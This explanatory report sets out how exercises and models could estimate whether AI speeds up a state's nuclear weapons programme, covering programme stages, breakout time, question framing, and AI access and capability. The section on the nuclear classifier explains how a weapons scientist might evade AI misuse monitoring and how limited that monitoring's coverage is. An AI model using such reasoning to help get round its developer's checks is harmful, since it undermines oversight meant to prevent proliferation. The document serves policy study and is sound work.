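# Wargames and tabletop exercises on whether AI speeds up state nuclear weapons programmes

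## What a state needs to build nuclear weapons, and what an exercise is

Nuclear proliferation is the acquisition of nuclear weapons by a state that does not have them. Nine states have them today, and many more have considered acquiring them. Ariel Levite and Toby Dalton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace count some thirty that explored the option between the 1950s and the 1980s (*Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, 2026). Most of those that came close to acquiring nuclear weapons stopped short or turned back.

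As artificial intelligence (AI) has become useful in research and engineering, governments and research institutes have begun to ask whether it would help the next state that tries to build nuclear weapons do so faster. Nobody can test this directly, so organisers bring together people who know about weapons programmes, inspections, intelligence and AI, give them a scenario and a set of assumptions, and collect their judgements. To follow or judge such an exercise, a reader needs a rough idea of what a weapons programme involves and what the different kinds of exercise can produce.

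### Acquiring a weapon and using one

Discussions of AI and nuclear weapons usually concern the use of the weapons rather than how a state builds them. Perry World House (2026), a global affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that public discussion tends to start from the image of an algorithm launching weapons on its own. This worry is about states that already have nuclear weapons, and whether software in their warning systems, chain of command or crisis planning makes a launch more likely.

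Diplomats, too, have worried mostly about the use of nuclear weapons. After a 2024 meeting in Geneva on the main non-proliferation treaty, Lindsay Rand (2024), in *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues*, described concerns that AI could leave leaders less time to decide, make a state doubt its forces would survive a first strike because of automated target detection, and make escalation more likely. Two years later, the first draft of a closing document for the treaty's review conference mentioned human control over nuclear weapons. Negotiators had dropped the phrase by the fourth revision, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), and the conference adopted no closing document. Most published games that combine AI with nuclear weapons also deal with use, and have players manage a crisis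 between states that already have nuclear weapons.

An exercise on acquisition differs from a crisis game in nearly every way that matters for its design. The state at the centre has no nuclear weapon, and the events take months or years, whereas those in a crisis game may take hours. The AI would be helping scientists, engineers, buyers and managers, and the main result is how much it changes the date when the state gets a weapon. A language model's tendency to escalate in a simulated crisis is not evidence about whether it could help anyone build a bomb.

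The two questions overlap at one point, because a state may decide to build nuclear weapons during a crisis. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) recounts that during the Middle East conflict of 2023 to 2025, Iranian officials threatened for the first time to build nuclear weapons if their adversaries crossed certain lines. An exercise on acquisition may well need the pressure of a crisis in its scenario, though its purpose is still to measure the programme.

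### The stages of a programme

A programme begins with a political decision, though not always a formal one. For years, leaders have to accept the cost and the risk of being caught. The state then needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, the fissile material that every nuclear weapon requires. It must turn that material into a usable weapon, a stage known as weaponisation. It must also have a means of delivery, such as a missile that can carry the weapon. Unless it is willing to do all this openly, it has to hide the work throughout.

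Levite and Dalton add another requirement, which they call militarisation. Armed forces need procedures, training and command arrangements before they can keep a nuclear weapon safe, protect it from attack and use it on orders. A state that has built a device may still lack most of these.

The stages overlap, so a state can work on a warhead and a missile before it has enough material. Levite and Dalton describe how one state may be close to having the material but well behind on everything else, while another may be in the reverse position. If AI helps with a stage that would have finished early anyway, it does not bring the weapon closer.

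Fissile material has historically been the main barrier. Neither kind occurs in nature in usable form, so a state has to produce it in specialised plants, which are normally tightly controlled and internationally monitored. Levite and Dalton single out the move from pilot to near-industrial production as difficult, costly and risky. That step requires equipment, special materials, infrastructure and skilled people, and a shortage of any one can delay the rest.

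Fissile material also dominates the literature because outsiders can observe and quantify its production more easily than anything else in a programme. Levite and Dalton think the resulting estimates can be "very misleading" for that reason. An exercise with the same focus could miss an effect of AI on the stages that are harder to observe.

### The treaty and the inspectors

The legal background is the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which opened for signature in 1968, took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties. It recognises only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. Every other party promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and agrees to inspections. In return, the treaty affirms a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all parties undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. A party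 may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

The treaty does not define what it means to "manufacture" a nuclear weapon. Levite and Dalton argue that in practice a state can therefore come very close to having a weapon without clearly violating the treaty, and that the negotiators understood this. Many states were willing to give up nuclear weapons only if they could keep the option of building them later.

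Safeguards are the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA applied them in 190 states in 2024. For 75 of these, which had accepted extra access for inspectors, it concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use. For another 61 that had accepted the same access, it could conclude this only for the material they had declared, which does not rule out a secret programme using undeclared material. The agency's remit covers only fissile material and related activities, and no international body has a mandate to check for weaponisation or delivery systems.

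All of this depends on inspectors having access to nuclear sites. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and a year later the IAEA (2026) told its board that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the declared material there. In November, Reuters (2026) reported in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* that inspectors had still not returned to any of the bombed sites or seen a plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared to the agency the year before. People who design exercises therefore cannot simply assume that safeguards will work as intended.

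### Latency and breakout time

Nuclear latency is the condition of a state that has much of the technology for a weapon but has not built one. It comes in degrees and describes capability, not intent. Thirty-one countries had the kind of facility that can produce fissile material at some point between 1939 and 2012, more than three times the number that have weapons now. Japan has had many of the relevant capabilities since the 1970s. Levite and Dalton estimate that it could probably build a weapon within months, but there is little public evidence that it plans to.

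Some states acquire latency deliberately to keep the option of building weapons open, which analysts call hedging. At its most advanced, hedging brings a state to the nuclear threshold, which Levite and Dalton define as the ability to produce at least one explosive device within roughly three to six months of a decision. Others use the term more loosely, and there is no generally agreed definition.

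Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough fissile material for one weapon once it decides to. The best-known estimates are for Iran. *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), from the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, gives two or three months before Iran's interim agreement of 2013, about a year under the 2015 nuclear deal, and three to six months by June 2020. By October 2023 the estimate was down to weeks. The changes came from how much equipment Iran ran and how much material it held, not from changes in its knowledge of how to make a weapon. The amounts of equipment and material depended on Iran's agreements with other governments and whether those agreements lasted.

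People often confuse breakout time, which is the time needed to produce enough material for one bomb, with the much longer time needed to build the bomb. Former US officials said weaponisation takes about a year. A leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020 estimated six months for the material and about two years for the bomb. A single untested weapon is of little use to a government that has just provoked other countries, so a state would probably want several before revealing its programme, which would take longer still.

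The estimates also tend to assume that the state would use its declared plants, which is doubtful for Iran. The US Congressional Research Service, in *Iran's Nuclear Program*, points out that inspectors would almost certainly notice production at known sites, so Tehran would probably turn to hidden ones. Levite and Dalton call that route "sneak-out". They presume it would be slower, but think it would be extremely hard to estimate rigorously how much slower. Anyone reporting the months AI saved in an exercise has to state which of these timelines they mean, because a large saving on one may be a small saving on another.

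### India's long pause

A nuclear programme's timetable may have little to do with the science. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1974 it exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device. Weapons did not follow soon afterwards, even though the explosion suggested that India had solved the main scientific problems.

India set off its first nuclear explosion in 1974, but according to Levite and Dalton, it probably did not begin to produce a stockpile of weapon components until sometime in the 1980s or early 1990s. During the 1990s it kept the parts unassembled but could put a bomb together in hours or days. It did not test weapons and declare itself a nuclear-weapon state until 1998. South Africa, by contrast, built a handful of weapons secretly and fairly quickly after the Soviet Union and the United States discovered its test site in 1977 and pressed it to stop.

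India set off a nuclear explosion in 1974, but for much of the next two decades it had not decided to manufacture weapons. Production also takes money and organisation that a single test does not, and how much each of these factors contributed to the delay cannot be determined from the published dates. Still, better scientific help seems unlikely to have removed most of the delay. A tool that sped up the research might have led to an earlier first test without much changing the date of the 1998 tests.

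The way a programme is organised can also distort what leaders believe about its pace. Iraqi nuclear scientists appear to have promised Saddam Hussein faster progress than was technically feasible, apparently to win his approval. This is a reason to be cautious about any estimate from inside a programme, and perhaps about assuming that a programme will finish two years sooner because its leader has been told that AI will save that much time.

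### Four methods

Suppose a foreign ministry imagines a state that has a civil nuclear industry but no nuclear weapons, and wants to know whether AI would help that state build a bomb sooner. The ministry could study this in four ways, which have easily confused names.

The simplest format is a tabletop exercise, a facilitated discussion in which participants take roles and respond to a scenario. The Naval Postgraduate School, a US military university, describes it as people meeting in a room to talk through what they would do in an emergency. The ministry might invite former inspectors, engineers and AI researchers for a day, take them through the imagined programme and ask where AI would make a difference. The exercise relies on the scenario and the participants' knowledge, and it produces a record of their reasoning, including their disagreements and the questions none of them could answer.

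In a wargame, the players' choices change what happens next. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) says there is no single accepted definition, and its own working definition refers to warfare. The US Joint Staff's wording, quoted by the naval affairs site CIMSEC, covers "conflict or competition", which fits this subject better because a proliferation game can run without any fighting. In such a game, one team would run the weapons programme while others played inspectors or a worried neighbouring state. If the first team built a hidden plant, another team might find it, and the first would have to deal with the consequences.

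Somebody has to decide whether the plant is found. This decision, called adjudication, can rest on written rules, a calculation or an umpire's opinion. In the free form of Kriegsspiel, the nineteenth-century Prussian war game, the umpire relied on precedent, experience and his own judgement. A wargame produces a chain of decisions and the players' reasons for them, not a measurement. The UK Ministry of Defence advises that a wargame is unlikely to be the right tool if the sponsor needs a number, and that it can show that an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable.

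Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting and combining experts' judgements, often as figures with ranges. The ministry would ask each expert the same precise question, such as how many months the whole programme would take with and without the AI, and would request low, high and best estimates. It would then combine the answers by a method fixed in advance. Nobody reacts to anybody else's moves, so the estimate takes the nervous neighbour into account only if someone thinks to ask about it.

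The last method is a computer model. The UK handbook defines a model as a representation of a system, and a simulation as the running of models over time. The ministry's analysts would enter how long each stage might take, which stages have to wait for others and how likely a setback is, and the computer would return a range of finishing dates. Models are expensive to set up, but analysts can then run them thousands of times, changing one assumption at a time, which no group of people could do. The dates can be no more reliable than the figures entered, and many of those figures will be experts' judgements because so few states have built a nuclear weapon.

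The methods work well together. A wargame can reveal a factor that the modellers overlooked, and a simulation can settle outcomes inside a wargame, although according to the handbook the simulation is not itself the game. In practice people use the labels loosely, and an event called a wargame may be a discussion. The test is whether any player's choice changed what the other players had to deal with next.

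## Framing the question: which state, which outcome, compared with what

Whichever method the foreign ministry picks, it needs to specify which state and which outcome it is asking about. If it only asks experts whether AI accelerates proliferation, some may picture a rich country with reactors and others a poor one under sanctions. They may also have different outcomes in mind, such as the date of the first bomb or whether anyone abroad would notice the work. If their answers differ, the ministry will not know whether they disagree about AI or have answered different questions.

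Organisers need to decide in advance on the type of state, the outcome to measure, the baseline (how the programme would go without the AI in question) and the time horizon.

Nuclear engineers had a similar difficulty when they tried to judge how easily a state could misuse different kinds of reactor. The Generation IV International Forum's *Evaluation Methodology for Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection* (2011), a procedure from a group of governments developing new reactors, has analysts describe the state, its aims and its strategy before they assess anything. It warns that readers may otherwise attribute a result to a threat that nobody analysed.

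### Three fictional states

Imagine an industrial state that has run power reactors for decades. It has nuclear engineers, precision manufacturers, large computing centres and plenty of money. Inspectors visit its sites regularly, and it has never tried to build a weapon.

An isolated state, by contrast, already has part of a weapons programme. Its scientists know a great deal about the stages they have worked on and much less about the rest. Sanctions make it hard for them to buy equipment, travel or hire foreigners.

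The newcomer is a rich state that has just ordered its first reactor. Perhaps a few dozen of its citizens have serious nuclear training, and it depends on foreign contractors for nearly everything else.

The industrial state has the least need for AI to explain things. Its engineers might use AI to get through more analysis or keep a large project on schedule, and they could afford to train models on their own data. *Revolution or Evolution* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a report for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation based on a year of surveys and interviews, concludes that states with strong expertise and resources stand to gain most. But AI could save little time for a state that can build a weapon within a year or so of deciding to, and its leaders might take longer than that to decide.

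AI could partly replace the colleagues that the isolated state's scientists cannot meet and the specialists they cannot hire. That may help the state more than faster analysis would help an industrial state. But good advice does not replace equipment that sanctions keep out. The state might also have to rely on models it can download and whatever computers it can get.

The newcomer has the largest gap in knowledge for AI to fill, but people with little training cannot easily tell a good answer from a wrong one. Many of the experts whom Bajema and Zarka interviewed doubted that anyone who needs AI for basic technical questions could put the answers into practice. The newcomer also has to build almost everything from scratch, which takes years however good the advice is. In a related debate about human help, Jacques Hymans, writing in *Security Studies*, questions the common belief that civil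 nuclear aid dangerously raises developing states' technical capacity to build weapons.

An estimate for one of these states is therefore of little use for the other two, and organisers should avoid averaging across them. This doesn't settle which state would gain most. For each state, organisers need to write down its skills, workforce, money, industry, existing nuclear facilities and goals. Goals matter because a government that would be content with one untested device has a different programme from one that wants a dozen weapons on missiles.

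### Helping the less skilled and raising the ceiling

Uplift is the difference between what an actor achieves with AI and what it would achieve with only its other tools. Bajema and Zarka use the word more narrowly, for help that gives less skilled people abilities otherwise out of their reach. They call it "raising the ceiling" when AI extends what skilled and well-equipped people can do.

A chatbot that explains textbooks well may help a beginner a great deal but be of no use to a veteran weapons designer. The veteran may get a lot out of a specialised model that the beginner could not set up. A test on students is therefore poor evidence of how much AI would help a national laboratory.

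This is more complicated for a state than for an individual. The isolated state has experts in some fields and beginners in others, so AI might extend what the experts can do while also training the beginners. Organisers should assess the effect on each group separately, then ask which group is delaying the programme.

The distinction also helps explain an apparent contradiction in *Revolution or Evolution*. In the main text, capable states gain the most, but in the appendix, AI potentially matters more to countries newly seeking nuclear weapons than to established nuclear powers, which have already refined their designs. Both can be true because a country can be new to nuclear weapons and still have excellent engineers, as the industrial state does. Summarising this as "AI favours newcomers" would lead readers to think of less capable countries.

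### Which outcome

The Generation IV International Forum uses six measures: technical difficulty, cost, time, type of material, probability of detection and the effort required of inspectors. It normally treats the first weapon as a key endpoint because it considers acquiring one a fundamental threshold, whatever the state's later ambitions. For an exercise on AI, the most useful outcomes are probably the time to a first weapon, the chance of finishing undetected, the cost, and the size of the arsenal some years later.

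AI can change one of these outcomes without changing another. Suppose the isolated state would take six years with or without AI, because the plant that produces its fissile material limits its progress and AI does not speed up the plant. But AI lets the state manage with fewer staff and fewer purchases abroad, so the experts raise its chance of finishing undetected from 20% to 40%. If the organisers asked only about time, they would report that AI made no difference. They would find the doubled chance of an undetected bomb only if they also asked about secrecy.

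Or suppose the industrial state gets its first weapon a third sooner, in 12 months instead of 18. Ten years later it may have the same number of weapons either way, because by then the total depends on its production capacity and on how many its leaders want. The effect of a cost saving also depends on the state. Saving a billion dollars might make little difference to the newcomer, while the isolated state might have to stop work without that saving.

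The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, interviewed 32 specialists for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (2025), without seeking a consensus. Several had serious concerns that AI combined with advanced manufacturing could make it easier to produce fissile material, especially in secret. NTI reports that interviewees also stressed how difficult it is to create and maintain a nuclear weapons enterprise. Separating these outcomes makes the answers easier to understand, because someone could hold both views and expect AI to have a large effect on secrecy but a small one on the eventual arsenal.

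Time to a first weapon can mislead as a measure because many programmes never finish. Of ten similar programmes, for example, four might succeed without AI, after eight years on average. With AI, the same four might succeed just as quickly, and two that would have failed might succeed after 14 years each. The average time among the successes would then rise from eight years to ten, although AI had slowed no programme down and two more states had acquired nuclear weapons. Organisers who ask about time should therefore also ask how likely the programme is to finish at all.

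Separate results are less tidy than a single combined score, but they let a minister see what changed. A committee of the US National Academies that reviewed methods for assessing proliferation risk found that some policymakers distrusted single-number results for such a complex problem. The committee also pointed out that adding up scores can look objective while hiding how much the total depends on experts' opinions.

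### Compared with what, and by when

An estimate of time saved depends on what it is compared with, and people often leave that out. Suppose an isolated state would need 96 months to build a nuclear weapon with no AI, 84 with models that anyone can download, and 78 with the most advanced model in existence. The advanced model saves 18 months compared with no AI, but only six compared with the tools the state would have had anyway. A government deciding whether to restrict that model needs the six-month figure. If a government instead wants to know how soon it might face a new nuclear-armed neighbour, it mostly needs the total of 78 months.

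The reactor analysts faced a similar problem, because a new nuclear plant can change what its owner is capable of. The Generation IV International Forum therefore asks analysts to specify whether they are assuming the state's abilities before or after the plant arrives. This line is harder to draw with AI, because the industrial state's engineers may already use it every day in their civil work. If so, an exercise that left AI out of the baseline would start from an outdated picture of the state's abilities.

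Bajema and Zarka also call for research to establish a baseline, but of the weapons-relevant abilities of current AI models. That would be valuable, but an exercise would still need a separate baseline for the programme. If participants think the isolated state would take anywhere from five to fifteen years without AI, a claim that AI saves it eight months deserves little confidence.

The choice of time horizon can determine whether AI appears to have an effect. If AI shortens a programme from eight years to six, asking whether the state has a weapon by a given date will show a difference only when that date falls between six and eight years. The answer is the same with or without AI at five years (no) and at ten (yes). Organisers can avoid this problem by collecting the full range of finishing dates, or at least by asking about several years.

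The organisers should also fix the start date. AI will keep improving while the programme runs, so a state that begins in 2030 will have better tools at every stage than one that began in 2026. Bajema and Zarka look five to ten years ahead, which is reasonable for policy but a long time in AI. Estimates for the later years depend heavily on what the organisers assume AI can do by then.

### Capability and intent

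So far we have assumed that the state has already decided to build a weapon. Bajema and Zarka argue that discussions of AI and weapons of mass destruction distort the risk by concentrating on capability (what a state could do) rather than intent (what it chooses to do). A threat materialises only when someone decides to pursue it, and historically capability and intent have rarely coincided.

The National Academies committee describes how some analysts relate proliferation risk to the likelihood that a state chooses a particular route to the bomb (*L*), the probability that it succeeds (*P*) and the consequences (*C*), and add up the risk from all the routes. In the simplest version, the risk from each route is *L* × *P* × *C*. Organisers learn about *P* from an exercise that begins with a state already building a weapon.

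Suppose there is a 2% chance that the newcomer tries to build a weapon, and a 40% chance that an attempt would succeed. The chance of a new nuclear-armed state is then 0.8%. If AI raises the chance of success to 60%, the chance of a new nuclear-armed state rises to 1.2%, an increase of four in a thousand. A headline saying that AI makes success 50% more likely would be accurate, but most readers would imagine a much more alarming increase.

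Some historical evidence supports this caution. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller accepts that civil nuclear power makes a state more capable of building weapons. But he finds that states with nuclear energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, or to succeed if they did. He gives a political explanation, which is that a civil programme attracts foreign intelligence agencies and inspectors and gives the state more to lose from sanctions.

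But that explanation is also a reason not to extend his finding to AI. A state that imports a reactor has to deal with foreign suppliers and usually with inspectors. It can download an AI model without either, so it might gain some capability without the restraints that Miller thinks offset it. In the mathematical model in *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining* (Spaniel, 2022), technical assistance shortens the time to a bomb but also shows the donor how proficient the recipient is, which helps the donor judge what else to offer it. A private conversation with a chatbot would probably not give foreign governments this information.

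Capability can change intent. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) analysed more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries receiving peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they also faced security threats. The causation may run the other way, since a government already thinking about a bomb has a reason to seek more agreements. Still, it is hard to believe that leaders ignore a project's difficulty when deciding whether to begin it.

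Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, apply this reasoning to AI. They suggest that states once put off by the complexity of building a bomb may come to see it as feasible. They also use the political scientist Vipin Narang's distinction between hedging, hiding (building a weapon in secret) and sprinting (racing for one openly). A state that hedges because it expects to be caught may start hiding if it thinks detection has become less likely.

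Allison and Herzog also discuss an objection from Alexander Montgomery, who thinks states may struggle to absorb new technology into their nuclear programmes, as they often have before. They answer that commercial AI is so widespread that most states will already have people who can use it, much as Ukraine's hobby drone racers became the core of its military drone operations. Drone pilots find out within minutes whether an idea works, so they are a limited guide to nuclear programmes, which may take years to discover a mistake. Allison and Herzog offer their formal model as a way to structure the problem, not as a prediction, so it does not settle the matter.

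If they are right even in part, studies that look only at capability could understate the risk. If AI raised the chance of success for the newcomer in the earlier example to 60% and also made its leaders twice as likely to try, the chance of a new nuclear-armed state would be 2.4%, three times what it was at the start. Nobody can say with any confidence whether AI's true effect on intent is a doubling or nothing. The National Academies committee found no model of states' motives with a record of success in real cases.

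Organisers should study whether a state would start a weapons programme separately from how the programme would go. They can tell one group of participants that the state has decided to build a weapon and ask how the work would proceed. In a separate session, they can give a different group the results and ask whether leaders who believed them would be more inclined to start a programme. They should publish the second group's answers as arguments, and not treat them as probabilities to be multiplied with the first group's results.

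### One question, rewritten

The ministry's original question was: "Would AI help a country get nuclear weapons faster?" A version that experts could answer, and that someone else could later check for consistency, might read:

> On 1 January 2028, the leaders of the isolated state described in your briefing decide to build a first nuclear weapon in secret. Assume that they do not change their minds and that no foreign government intervenes. How many months will the state take to complete one weapon, with or without a missile to carry it, (a) if its staff can use only the AI models that were free to download on that date, and (b) if they can also use the advanced model described in your briefing? For each case, give low, best and high estimates, assuming the programme succeeds. Then give the chance that it succeeds by the end of 2032, 2035 and 2038, and the chance that it succeeds before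 any foreign government finds out.

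## Setting the assumptions about what AI can do

The ministry's rewritten question refers to an advanced model "described in your briefing", so the briefing needs to describe that model. If it only says "advanced AI", a participant who has tried a chatbot a few times and one who manages teams of AI agents will picture very different tools.

The description of the AI has to cover how the state gets access to it as well as how capable it is. A highly capable model that refuses to discuss weapons may be less useful to a weapons programme than a weaker model without that restriction.

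### Hosted, downloadable and in-house AI

Most people use hosted models, which run on the developer's computers. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, screen conversations with filters, and close the accounts of people who misuse it. Companies call these measures safeguards, but in the nuclear field that word already means inspections, so a briefing should call them AI safeguards. They have gaps, such as the one described in The Next Web's headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

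Users can also lose access to a hosted model suddenly. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, to close its two newest models to all foreign nationals. Anthropic complied by shutting them down for everyone, according to *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula. By September the company was offering a successor to the general public. Still, a government planning a secret six-year programme would be unwise to depend on a foreign company's servers, especially as government staff would be telling that company what they were working on.

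Downloadable models, often called open-weight models, avoid both problems. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing equipment can run the model privately. The developer may have trained the model to refuse certain requests, but cannot enforce those refusals, watch what users do or take the model back.

An in-house system is one that a state trains on its own data. Few states could build a leading model from scratch, so most would adapt a downloadable one.

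Of the three fictional states, the industrial state can use all of these, and its civil work gives it an innocent reason to ask hosted models about reactors. The isolated state would mostly have to rely on downloadable models, perhaps adapted with records from its existing programme. The newcomer can pay for hosted models and buy computers, but it has almost no nuclear data of its own.

A state might also steal the weights of a hosted model and run it without the developer's filters. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes unreleased weights as high-value targets and cites FBI warnings that China and other states are going after US AI companies. The organisers should decide whether theft is possible in their scenario, because otherwise some participants will assume it is and others won't.

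### Why a state's own data may matter more than the model

General models learn largely from public text, and governments have tried for decades to keep the details of nuclear weapons out of it. A newer model may therefore reason better without knowing much more about the secret parts of a programme. A state's own records may be its best source on those parts.

The US weapons laboratories are the best-documented example. CSIS explains that they hold decades of archived scientific data, much of it disorganised, and run supercomputer simulations that produce data nobody else has. It quotes the Nobel laureate David Baker, who credited much of his success in designing proteins with AI to the quality of biology's databases.

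The US government is now trying to use these archives. In November 2025 the White House launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up research with AI, and put the Department of Energy in charge. Seven of its 26 published challenges focus on nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. One would use AI to search old records that include classified experiments, weapons tests and handwritten notes. Another is meant to help weapons designers and producers work together faster. Some of the seven have defensive aims, such as spotting signs of proliferation.

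The laboratories also use commercial models. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, and staff across the national laboratories regularly use OpenAI models for hundreds of applications, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models*. Anthropic lists introducing Claude at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, among its past projects with the department.

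This suggests that experts with excellent data find AI worth having. It is much weaker evidence about a state trying to build its first bomb, because the United States has been designing, testing and maintaining nuclear weapons since the 1940s, and because a list of planned projects does not measure how much time AI saves.

A state without nuclear weapons has no weapons tests to learn from. The industrial state has good records of its civil work. The isolated state has records of the stages it has already attempted, including its failures, but it probably needs most help with the stages it hasn't reached. An in-house AI system drawing on these records might therefore help least where a first programme is stuck, and no archive contains the practical skills the programme also needs.

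However, a better model may get more out of poor records and might work out some of what is missing. The US laboratories evidently want both good models and good data. I would be wary of any briefing that gave the state a powerful model without specifying what data its staff could give it.

### What AI companies have published about nuclear risk

AI companies test new models for dangerous abilities, but their recent reports offer little evidence on nuclear weapons. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy had a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which the online post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* reproduces. Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 still used that four-part heading. But the weapons-production thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, cover chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *System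 Card* (2026), the safety report for its September models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, has long chapters on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity but no nuclear section. OpenAI (2026) opened its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, released the same month, with the model's cybersecurity rating.

Without a nuclear result, organisers have to borrow evidence from other fields or make an assumption and label it as one. The lack of a result does not show that the risk is low.

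Another of Anthropic's thresholds is more relevant to a state. It covers AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect international security, such as weapons development. For now, Anthropic tests for this only in AI research, which it considers easier to assess. In September it concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not close to replacing the company's own researchers. That assessment did not test weapons research, where progress may depend on different things.

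### Why tests of novices say little about a state

Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic asked how much more people with a basic science education could achieve in up to a year with full access to a model than with the online resources of 2023. The isolated state has trained specialists and many years, and it can already download models far better than anything available in 2023. The ministry would therefore learn little about that state from such a test, whatever the result.

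Anthropic's current threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is closer to the case of a national nuclear programme. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, and asks whether a model could replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists. That is still a much smaller effort than a national nuclear programme, and the baseline is still a world with only the best AI of 2023, not the models that people can already download.

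The Next Web reports that Anthropic used to ask whether AI could "significantly help" with novel weapons and now asks whether it could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The company says its models may give significant uplift to relevant actors without meeting the new threshold, so an exercise organiser who read "below the threshold" as "no effect" would be making a serious mistake.

The September system card has some evidence about skilled users, though in other fields. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, which means it saved them significant time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Two chemistry experts considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero. With so few experts, a different panel could easily have produced a different result. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught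 more of its errors, which suggests that newcomers would catch fewer.

Anthropic also describes a tabletop exercise in which PhD biologists paired with AI specialists had 16 hours to plan how to defend a crop against an imagined disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists and three had only general microbiologists. The teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

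This gives some support to the idea that AI could stand in for specialists the isolated state cannot hire. But the evidence comes from only five teams, which wrote plans and did not have to make anything work.

### The nuclear classifier and the limits of outside checks

The most direct public evidence on nuclear misuse comes from Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. NNSA staff began a pilot test of Claude in a secure environment in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that a presidential memorandum that October called for more AI safety tests in classified settings. Firstpost reported that Anthropic had disclosed no findings from the pilot because of the nature of the work.

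The partners did publish results for a filter they built afterwards. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes it as distinguishing a scientist asking about reactors from a spy seeking weapons secrets. The NNSA drew up a list of warning signs that it could share with a private company, and Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones. On several hundred artificial test prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. In real use it raised false alarms, for instance over conversations about news from the Middle East, which a later review step cleared.

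The 95% figure measures how well a classifier recognises certain conversations, so it is a poor estimate of the chance that a hosted model's developer catches a weapons scientist. Misses are unlikely to be independent, so two worrying conversations could both go undetected more often than the one time in 370 that independent 5.2% chances would give (0.052 × 0.052 ≈ 0.0027). A scientist trying to avoid attention will not write like a test prompt, and at launch Anthropic applied the classifier to only part of Claude's traffic. The ministry also cannot use the figure to estimate how much the model could help if nobody stopped it.

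Politics may also interrupt this kind of work. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that the administration gave the order on 27 February after a dispute over AI safeguards. A week later, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) noted that the classifier was among the projects the dispute might affect.

Secrecy makes assumptions about what AI can do hard to check. People with access to classified information can judge whether a model's answer about weapons is right but usually cannot publish their reasons, while people without access may not recognise a dangerous answer. OpenAI recruited nine specialists with government and industry experience to probe an early version of its o1 model that had no safety refusals. This brought in expertise but did not let outsiders repeat the test. Even outside the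 nuclear field, Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, partly because those results depend on the company's internal testing tools.

A ministry may be able to ask its own cleared experts whether a briefing's assumptions about AI are reasonable, but a research institute usually can't, so it should present them as assumptions rather than established facts.

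### Workshops on theft and sabotage

In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation held workshops for AI developers and nuclear security experts. The Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* describes discussions about whether AI could help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a nuclear facility. The participants set weapons development aside because it is hard to assess without classified information, so the workshops are not a direct precedent for exercises on state weapons programmes.

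They concluded that the main obstacle for such an attacker is access to nuclear material, not knowledge. This conclusion does not apply to a state that intends to produce its own material, because knowledge may affect how quickly the state can produce it.

Lackner and Kara (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* that some experts at the workshops questioned how much the newest models add, since older tools can also sift large amounts of data. Exercise organisers should ask anyone who credits a new model with saving time how much it adds over older tools.

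### How quickly the assumptions go out of date

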